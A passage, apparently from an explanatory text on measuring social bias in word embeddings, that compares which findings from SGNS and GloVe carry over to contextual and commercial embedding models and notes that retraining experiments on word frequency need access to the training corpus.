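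| Each word has one bias score | Does not carry over |
| Training enlarges the lean of stereotyped words | Untested where the corpus is secret |
| Removing a few documents can reverse a score | Untested where the corpus is secret |

The effect of word frequency falls between these groups. Ethayarajh found a related fault in contextual vectors, which are not spread evenly in all directions. This can raise the cosine between unrelated texts, so Yadav avoids comparing raw cosines between model families. But the experiment that revealed the frequency effect in SGNS and GloVe required shuffling the corpus and retraining. A research group could do this with a small contextual model, but only the developer of a commercial text embedding model has the corpus needed to repeat the experiment on it.
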